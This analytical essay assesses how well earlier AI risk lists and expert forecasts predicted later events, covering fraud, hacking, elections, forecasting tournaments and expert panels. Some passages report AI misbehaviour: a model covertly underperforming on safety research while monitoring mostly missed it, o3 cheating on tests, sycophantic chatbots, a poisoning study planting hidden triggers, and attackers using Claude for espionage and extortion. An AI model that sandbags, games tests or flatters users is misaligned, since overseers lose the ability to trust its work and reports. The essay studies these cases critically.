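The 13 items in the table are not a random sample. The 2018 report has 19 short scenarios and the crime ranking has 20 entries, so these two lists alone contain three times as many candidates as the table. Some entries were too vague to score. For example, the 2021 AI100 panel listed "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating AI as the answer to every problem, among the most pressing dangers, but no event would show whether this came true. Leaving such entries out makes the lists look more accurate.

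### Fraud and fake recordings

The experts who ranked AI crimes put fake audio and video first, which was probably their best judgment. University College London's announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), gives the example of a caller who gets money by impersonating someone's son or daughter.

In February 2025, criminals in Italy used a clone of defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice to ask wealthy businesspeople for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred almost €1 million, which the police later traced and froze. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior American officials through text messages and AI-generated voice messages.

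Brundage and colleagues warned of this use of speech synthesis in 2018, when companies were already starting to sell the technology. They saw no obvious reason why its output could not become indistinguishable from a real recording. The first well-known fraud followed in 2019, when the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a caller who sounded like his boss. Such fraud became common several years after the warning, so a bank that read the 2018 report would have had time to stop relying on voices as proof of identity.

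The report also suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video call. Something similar happened in early 2024, when criminals used fake versions of an employee's colleagues in a video conference to obtain about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. That was roughly a year after the five-year deadline.

AI's role is harder to measure in phishing, where attackers send messages that appear to come from a trusted source. A summary by xuanjin001, *AI Index Report 2026*, lists romance scams using deepfakes and AI-assisted phishing sites targeting bankrupt retailers among the notable incidents of 2025. But a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. Brundage and colleagues foresaw this problem too, warning that evidence of a successful phishing campaign may not show whether the attackers used AI.

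### Hacking

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, so the hacking entries test foresight better than those on developments already under way. The best program in a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the American military research agency, had done badly against human security experts, but Brundage and colleagues expected rapid improvement.

That improvement has come. Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*) writes that the latest AI100 panel reports that AI systems have found serious security flaws in code. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the year's surge in recorded flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so if the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

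The 2018 entry was about malicious use, however, and defenders find flaws in order to fix them. Nobody outside the criminal groups can say with much confidence how many of the new flaws criminals found first, so the mark of "widespread" applies to the discovery of flaws, not to attacks.

The clearest case of automated hacking is an attack on about 30 organisations, described by Anthropic in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its AI model, Claude, carried out 80% to 90% of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of the targets. This is strong evidence that the method works, but a single campaign doesn't show that it is widespread.

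An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, matches the 2018 list even more closely. It describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Claude examined the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that criminals would use AI to estimate what victims could pay and to automate dealings with them.

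Both cases came more than two years after the report's deadline. Some security professionals' forecasts were even further off. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents at a 2017 security conference expected attackers to use AI within a year. Attackers may have used AI in smaller ways within that year without being noticed, but the large documented campaigns came about eight years after the survey.

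Anthropic is also not a neutral source, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another of its founders, Jack Clark, helped write the 2018 report. Nothing suggests that this influenced the company's findings, and an AI developer can see misuse that nobody else can. But independent confirmation of the findings would make the marks more reliable.

Brundage and colleagues also imagined criminals using AI-found flaws to infect hundreds of millions of devices and force tens of millions of people to pay €300 each. If 20 million people had paid, the total would have been €6 billion. An outbreak on that scale would be hard to overlook, yet the 2026 AI100 panel still describes cybersecurity only as an area in which powerful AI systems might cause real-world harm. Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were illustrations rather than definitive forecasts, so neither this scenario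 nor the ones that came true should count heavily in judging their accuracy.

A successful attack that poisons training data may stay hidden. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger that made language models of several sizes produce gibberish. The experiment shows that the 2018 concern was realistic, but not whether anyone has done the same to a commercial product.

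### Driverless cars and drones

Driverless vehicles used as weapons were in the top group of the crime ranking, and the examples in the 2018 report include terrorists using them to deliver explosives or cause crashes. The concern is that an attacker would not need to be in the car and could use several at once.

On 1 January 2025 a man drove a pick-up truck into a crowd in New Orleans, and another man drove a vehicle that exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Neither attack used a driverless vehicle, but the Las Vegas attacker had asked ChatGPT for information about explosives.

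These attacks show that ordinary vehicles are still an easy option for attackers, but they don't rule out attempts to use a driverless one. Police may have stopped a plot without announcing it, and a proper check would need to cover police and court records in many countries. "Cannot be judged" is therefore a safer rating than "not seen". The experts also looked ahead to 2035, when driverless cars will be more common. If there has still been no attack with a driverless car by then, the high rank will look like a mistake about what attackers find convenient.

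Drone attacks have come closer to what the 2018 report predicted. Hamas and the Islamic State had attacked people with drones before it came out, so the new part of its warning was autonomy and scale. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones launched from trucks parked nearby, which matches the predicted scale and the distance between the attackers and their targets. However, President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot, whereas Brundage and colleagues had imagined one person controlling many. The attack was also a state's military operation, so it is weak evidence about what a small terrorist group could do.

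### Persuasion, surveillance and elections

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake television bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The video was almost exactly what Brundage and colleagues described in 2018, but Connolly won, and the video did not have the effect they feared.

AI risk lists often seem to predict misuse more accurately than its effects. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found examples of AI-related election misinformation in more than a dozen countries in 2024. The effects of this misinformation were unclear, and many people had expected them to be larger. The lists were therefore more accurate about the existence of fake videos than about their effects on elections.

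The 2026 AI100 panel emphasises a slower effect. It concludes that AI-generated material has ended the century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy evidence. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this, and that people might find it easier to deny genuine recordings. This loss of trust could matter more than any single fake, but it is much harder to date or measure.

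*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found in experiments that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

But the 2018 entry was about hidden campaigns that target individual voters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. So AI can persuade people, as Brundage and colleagues predicted, but the covert method they worried about may be a poor way to do it. The rating of "partial"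 seems right until someone measures the effect on votes.

States have adopted automated surveillance more openly. In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its rules on women's head coverings. That month Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. The forecast counts as a hit, but it had little value as a warning because China was already using technology to monitor and censor its citizens in 2018, as the report mentions.

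### Bias and jobs

The UK Barometer's most prominent concerns included algorithmic bias, AI decisions that nobody can explain, and the collection of personal data without meaningful consent, as Computer Weekly reports in *AI bias and privacy issues require more than clever tech*. Researchers had been discussing all three for years. The panellists were asked about current and emerging risks in particular sectors, so they had no reason to leave out familiar ones.

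The concern about bias was justified. In December 2025 the Home Office acknowledged that, at some settings, software used in police searches was more likely to wrongly match black and Asian people than white people. The difference in error rates does not show how many people the police wrongly questioned or arrested.

The first AI100 panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. According to a United Nations University summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working as software developers has dropped by almost a fifth since 2024, and one in three employers in a survey expects to reduce its workforce over the next year. The fall in developer employment is consistent with AI replacing the simpler tasks that companies used to give to beginners. But it could also have other causes, such as excessive hiring a few years earlier, so it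 supports only a partial mark for the panel's forecast.

### Recent harms looked up in the old lists

To look for misses, the next table compares six harms or failures that became prominent in 2025 and 2026 with the main entries in the older lists: the 2018 scenarios, the 20 crimes, the Barometer's headline concerns, and the dangers that the AI100 panels emphasised. It leaves out passing remarks because they would have given readers little warning.

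| Harm or failure | Evidence | Nearest earlier warning | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | October 2025: possible signs in 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users | AI100, 2016: less contact between people because of AI entertainment | Partial |
| Sexual deepfakes | January 2026: British regulator investigates X over images made with the chatbot Grok | 2018: face-swapped adult videos as a threat to trust in video | Partial |
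| AI in military targeting | November 2026: AI100 panel calls military AI a transformative force in active conflicts | 2018: autonomous weapons, mainly in the hands of attackers | Partial |
| Models that cheat on tasks | June 2025: OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of tests | 2018: attackers may exploit badly designed goals | Weak |
| Chatbots that flatter users | April 2025: OpenAI withdraws an update to its GPT-4o model | None | None |
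| Models that covertly underperform | November 2026: GPT-6 Astra does worse work on safety research without saying so | None | None |

None of the six has a clear match. A generous reviewer might count the first four as flagged and a strict one would count none, so a sensitivity calculated from this table could be anywhere from 0% to 67%. Six cases are also far too few for a reliable figure, and somebody else might have chosen six different ones. There are plenty to choose from, as recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to xuanjin001's summary.

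The near misses are more informative than the total. By the time Brundage and colleagues finished *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), people were already using AI to put other people's faces into pornographic videos. The report described this as an early sign that viewers would no longer be able to believe what they saw, but it did not discuss the harm to the people in the videos, most of whom are women. Someone who acted on the warning might have invested in ways to authenticate news footage. That would not help a schoolgirl whose classmates had made a fake nude picture of her, because the picture can harm her even if everybody knows it is fake.

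The crime ranking may also have undervalued personal harm because its experts focused on how many victims each offender could reach. They considered AI-assisted stalking extremely damaging to individuals but ranked it low because it could not operate at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*. But a crime can also become common when many offenders each target a few people. Sexual deepfakes spread this way because cheap tools allowed many offenders to target one or two people each. A panel that considers only how many victims one offender can reach will underrate such crimes.

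The lists also included emotional dependence, but in a different form. The 2016 AI100 panel worried that AI entertainment might reduce contact between people. In 2021, one of the 14 questions was about using AI to give physical and emotional support to people in need. Brundage and colleagues predicted that criminals would use convincing chatbots to win people's trust through long conversations.

The chatbots that people became attached to were ordinary commercial products. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and does not measure how many of these users came to harm.

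### Why the lists missed failures of the models themselves

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a particularly unexpected failure. On matched coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making AI more capable. The model did not say it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance.

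The 2018 report is not at fault for missing this, because Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out unintended harm, which they considered the subject of a separate field, AI safety. They also excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise without anyone intending harm, such as companies or countries cutting corners on safety in a race to develop AI. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent". The crime ranking could not include covert underperformance either, because no criminal is involved.

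Researchers outside these panels had already described related problems in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, explains how a system can earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. METR, a research group that tests AI models, recently found this kind of cheating in OpenAI's o3. Brundage and colleagues cite the 2016 paper, but mention badly designed goals only as a weakness that attackers might exploit. A government that read only lists of AI misuse would have missed the 2016 paper's warning.

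The AI100 panels have less of an excuse because their subject was AI as a whole. The 2016 panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to soon. It found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. That year, the global conservation panel put artificial superintelligence on its list. The AI100 panel was right that AI posed no imminent threat, and covert underperformance does not prove that a model has lasting goals. But the panel's statement gave readers little reason to prepare for models that work against their instructions. By 2026, a new AI100 panel had concluded that risks once seen as pure science fiction were emerging.

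In both tables, the lists did best when a known kind of wrongdoer used AI to do a familiar thing more cheaply, such as impersonating someone or breaking into a computer. They did worse when the harm came from an ordinary product or from the model's own behaviour. Experts may be biased towards dangers that are easier to picture, such as a criminal rather than a helpful chatbot that causes harm. But the organisers' choice of subject would produce the same pattern, and two of the main lists were about deliberate misuse from the start. Separating the two explanations would require finding an older scan that explicitly asked for both kinds of harm.

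### Marks that another judge might change

Several of the 13 marks are open to dispute:

- **Phishing** could drop to "partial", because nobody knows what share of it involves AI.
- **Software flaws** could drop to "partial" if only malicious discoveries count.
- **Drones** could drop to "not seen" if the item requires autonomous attacks by criminals or terrorists.
- **Jobs** could become "cannot be judged", because the cause of the fall is uncertain.
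- **Hacking and persuasion** could rise to "widespread" if a reviewer gives more weight to what AI can do than to how often people have used it that way.

With all the stricter marks, eight items would have come true at least in part, including three that became widespread. With all the more generous marks, those counts would be ten and seven. Most of these items therefore came true in some form under either set of marks, but the claim that most became widespread does not hold under both.

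Even the firmer claim has no baseline. An intelligent reader of technology news in 2018 might also have predicted fake videos, better phishing and more surveillance. The person who marked the items also chose them, already knowing the outcomes, so the selection is more likely to favour memorable successes. In a fairer check, independent judges would mark all 39 entries in the 2018 and 2020 lists.

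## Expert forecasts of AI progress: errors of timing

AI risk lists seldom say when a danger will arrive, so evidence of experts' timing errors has to come from surveys and tournaments that asked for dates or probabilities. Since 2022, most of these panels have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability. One survey of researchers was wrong by almost three decades about a mathematical milestone. The panels' record on how AI would change work and the economy is shorter and more mixed.

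### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields relevant to human survival. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually good record on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

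By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had reached their resolution dates. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
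| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four. They gave the Olympiad result almost four times as much probability, but still put the odds against it at more than ten to one. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect language models in general improving faster than people expected.

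Across all 38 questions, however, neither group did better. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. This may be partly because the experts were more optimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Optimism therefore made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Each field had different experts, though, so this could also be a coincidence.

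Unlike most of the scans in earlier sections, the tournament included baselines for comparison. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. But many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which are easier for such rules to predict, so the rules' success doesn't mean that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

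### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences almost identical questions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, about four times as many as the 2022 survey.

In both 2016 and 2022, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better than humans by around 2060. By October 2023, fourteen months after the 2022 round, that date had fallen to 2047. Over the same period, the date for machines being able to take over every occupation fell from 2164 to 2116. These two changes are why AI Impacts said that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades.

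ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, so a revision was reasonable, but its size suggests that the 2022 forecasts rested on little firm evidence. Forecasters who use their information well should not be able to predict which way they will revise next. If their dates keep moving earlier, they are probably adjusting too slowly. A single large revision is weaker evidence of slow adjustment, especially since the rounds did not survey the same people.

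The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the year of the survey did. In 2023 the dates for "every task" and "every occupation" were 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. The analyst's choices also affect the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then has to fit a curve to each respondent's pairs and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. A headline such as "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore leaves out several decisions that could have changed the year.

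The surveys' narrower milestones are easier to check. After the 2016 round, progress in language and programming was faster than the researchers expected, and progress in games and robotics was slower. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave these forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers therefore did only slightly better than someone who always says 50%. Their score had been 0.19 until the scorer reassessed two milestones, which cut their advantage over that baseline by a third. The score therefore depends heavily on the criteria for deciding whether a milestone has been met.

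Where the 2022 forecasts were wrong, AI mostly progressed faster than the researchers expected. They expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer factual questions better than an expert, but it did both within months.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports another survey, conducted in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

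Measuring a forecast's error in years can exaggerate how surprised the forecaster should have been. Someone whose median date for a milestone is 2054 may still think it has a fair chance of happening by 2030, since nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. Readers can't see this when a survey reports only the median, so it is better to ask forecasters for the probability by several fixed dates, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in its newer project.

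### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Its launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

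Most of the questions look ahead to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already overtaken some of the forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast was about five years too slow, but GPT-5.2's score is based on only 15 problems. It solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three. The margin of error on its score runs from about 15% to 58%.

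The forecasts for time horizons are more informative. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would take. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase was more than 80% of what the median expert had expected over eight months. Some of that progress had probably happened before the survey opened but had not yet been measured.

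The same survey produced LEAP's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date with even odds is roughly 2057. (About 62% of 80% is 50%, and the 62nd percentile of the experts' dates lies about midway between their median and their 75th percentile of 2065.) The superforecasters' median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', although superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022.

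LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can measure how their forecasts change without changes in membership distorting the results. In 2025 and again in 2026, participants rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes were modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

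Among the more recent surveys, the ninth round covered catastrophes and crime, and the tenth covered health, lifespan and wealth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth round, which includes the possibility of a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Nobody will be able to score such forecasts for a long time.

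### When the rules and the event come apart

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems shows that a forecast can be correct under its rules and still mislead. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems. Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

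Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave just 2% for 2027 because of the rules for when a problem counts as solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must accept the solution, and it requires at least two years to pass after publication. Mayland explains this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He will get an excellent score, and the median expert's 10% will count as too high, even though OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution more than a year before the deadline.

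Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, so he was not sceptical about the mathematics. But someone who saw only the figure for 2027 would have concluded that AI was nowhere near solving these problems. Todd points out that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years. Even the 2030 question could therefore resolve as a "no". The only earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after the proof was published, and a similar delay here would last until 2033.

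LEAP's organisers also misinterpreted the answers to one of their own questions. They asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and first presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most will not. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

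### Which way the errors run

Since 2022, forecasts of how well AI would do on tests of ability have mostly been too low. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared his own and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. It scored 94% by September. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a separate survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 had already been exceeded by the end of 2024.

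Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected low scores to rise by the same amount each year, when they tend to multiply. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, 8% is a better guess for the next year than 6%, and 16% for the year after.

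But early checks like this exaggerate the bias. A forecast that is too slow can be proved wrong as soon as the event happens, while one that is too fast can't be proved wrong until its date arrives. So anyone who checks forecasts for 2030 in 2026 will find only the ones that were too slow. The 2022 tournament doesn't have this problem, because its questions had already come due. All four of its AI outcomes were still higher than the forecasters expected, so the bias towards slowness is probably real, though smaller than the most striking examples suggest.

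The tendency to expect AI progress too late is also recent, and not all forecasters share it. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about robotics. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies have been slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In technology Delphi surveys such as Japan's, respondents more often expected developments too early than too late.

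### Effects on society

There is little evidence from expert panels that experts overestimate how quickly AI will change society, although people often say that they do this while underestimating what AI can do. Such overestimates are plausible, because a hospital or a court can take years to adopt a tool that already works.

Some evidence points the other way. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of US work by the end of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right.

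The best-known overestimates come from individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as failures, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so this failure rate is weak evidence about experts in general.

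A better test will come at the end of 2027. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. LEAP's median expert expects 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland expects 2.2%, which would require it only to double every year, because he thinks regulation and the need to expand city by city will slow adoption. If his forecast is closer, this will be one of the first clear cases of an AI panel overestimating a social change. That outcome is fairly likely, given the tournament's errors on hydrogen and carbon capture, which also need expensive equipment.

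### Why short-term accuracy is weak evidence about catastrophes

In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions did not agree about catastrophic risks, so everyone else cannot simply adopt their view. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, which gives no support to either the pessimists or the optimists. With so few questions, many of them easy, the scores may separate good forecasters from bad ones too poorly to reveal a modest link.

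There are good reasons to expect only a weak link between short-term accuracy and accuracy about catastrophes. A forecaster can do well over three years by assuming that little will change, but that assumption fails in a catastrophe. Experts also necessarily have no track record of predicting AGI, which makes their calibration difficult to judge, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

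More results won't settle the matter soon either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in LEAP's ninth survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If another group put the chance by 2030 at 3%, and no such catastrophe happened by then, the first group would have given that outcome a probability of 99.7% and the second 97%. The evidence would favour the first group by a factor of only 1.03, so both could reasonably keep their views.

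Experts disagree by at least that much. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those questions had no 2050 cutoff and covered a wider range of outcomes, so the figures are not directly comparable with LEAP's. But we could not tell from short-term scores which of the two groups is closer to the truth.

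The institute now also publishes catastrophe forecasts made by AI models, and the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters. That comparison uses only questions that have already resolved, so it has the same limitation.

Errors about the speed of AI progress matter when a risk estimate depends on that speed. Someone who considered an AI catastrophe unlikely before 2050 mainly because they thought capable systems were decades away should have reconsidered after the results in mathematics. Someone who expected capable systems soon, but thought people would be able to control them, has learned much less from those results. A reviewer would need forecasters' reasons as well as their probabilities to tell these two cases apart.

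## How far to trust a scan of AI risks

A scan of AI risks is usually good enough evidence to justify looking into the items on its list and taking cheap precautions against them. It is weaker evidence about how likely those items are, and weaker still about risks it doesn't mention. A reader with a new list can judge it in five steps:

1. Find out what kind of scan it is. Did the panel propose issues freely, rank known candidates or rate broad categories?
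2. Find the tested scans that it most resembles.
3. Take their hit rate as a starting point, using a strict definition of success.
4. Note what the panel left out on purpose.
5. For each item, compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would probably prevent.

The table covers the first three steps.

| Kind of AI list | Nearest tested scan | Record |
|---|---|---|
| New developments proposed by participants | Global conservation scan for 2010 | 5 of 15 had widespread effects |
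| Ranking of known candidates | British species scan; UK health scan | 10% of species established; 14% of flagged technologies had the impact |
| Statements with dates | Japan's Delphi surveys | 10–28% fully realised in about 20 years |
| Ways to misuse AI | Older AI risk lists | 3 to 7 of 13 items widespread, depending on the judge |
| Broad categories | World Economic Forum risk reports | No usable hit rate |

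### The steps applied to a list from 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 categories of risk, such as fraud, loss of privacy and power centralisation. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% if nobody took further measures. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

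Although this was a Delphi study, it resembles the World Economic Forum's survey more than the conservation scan, because the experts rated broad categories that the organisers had chosen. One of the five most severe risks, for example, is "false or misleading information", which is certain to occur in some form. This leaves no tested hit rate to start from. The experts' own percentages can't serve as one, because Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

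The definition of catastrophe is another problem, because it covers either a financial loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), so a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A reader can't tell which threshold an expert had in mind. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%.

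The study left out anything after 2030, and its scale of harm did not directly cover animals or AI systems. It also didn't assess which precautions would work or what they would cost, so a reader has to find that out elsewhere before the last step.

### How AI differs from the tested fields

The British species panel chose from 591 species, but AI has no such pool of candidates. Saeri and colleagues took their categories from a repository of 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. It covers only risks people had already thought of, and nobody knows how many it omits. None of the older AI lists included the risk of models that covertly underperform.

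The shortage of past cases affects some AI risks much more than others. Experts can start from a base rate for fraud, which has victims and known costs, but they have none for losing control of an AI system. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without historical base rates, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. Two of those three are among the five most severe risks on the list, so some of the highest-ranked risks have the least evidence.

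AI also changes too fast for a ten-year check. In the seven months between Saeri and colleagues' last round and the publication of their results, the longest software task that AI could reliably complete at least doubled, by METR's measure. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of them sell AI or security services, so they are not neutral. But if they are right, even an annual scan could come too late. Because AI changes so fast, though, reviewers can learn something from checking an AI list after only a year or two.

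Another difference is that criminals, unlike beetles, may change their plans because a panel has listed them. If banks strengthen the checks that a list recommends, fraudsters have a reason to attack something else. The listed risk then looks like a false alarm, even though the harm has occurred in another form. The closest tested case is the American intelligence forecast about terrorism, which was right about the general threat but wrong about the targets. Precautions that work against many methods, such as quickly freezing suspicious payments, are therefore safer than those that guard only against the listed one.

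### Cryptography and knowledge inside companies

AI companies sometimes know about a risk before any outside panel could. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer, post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

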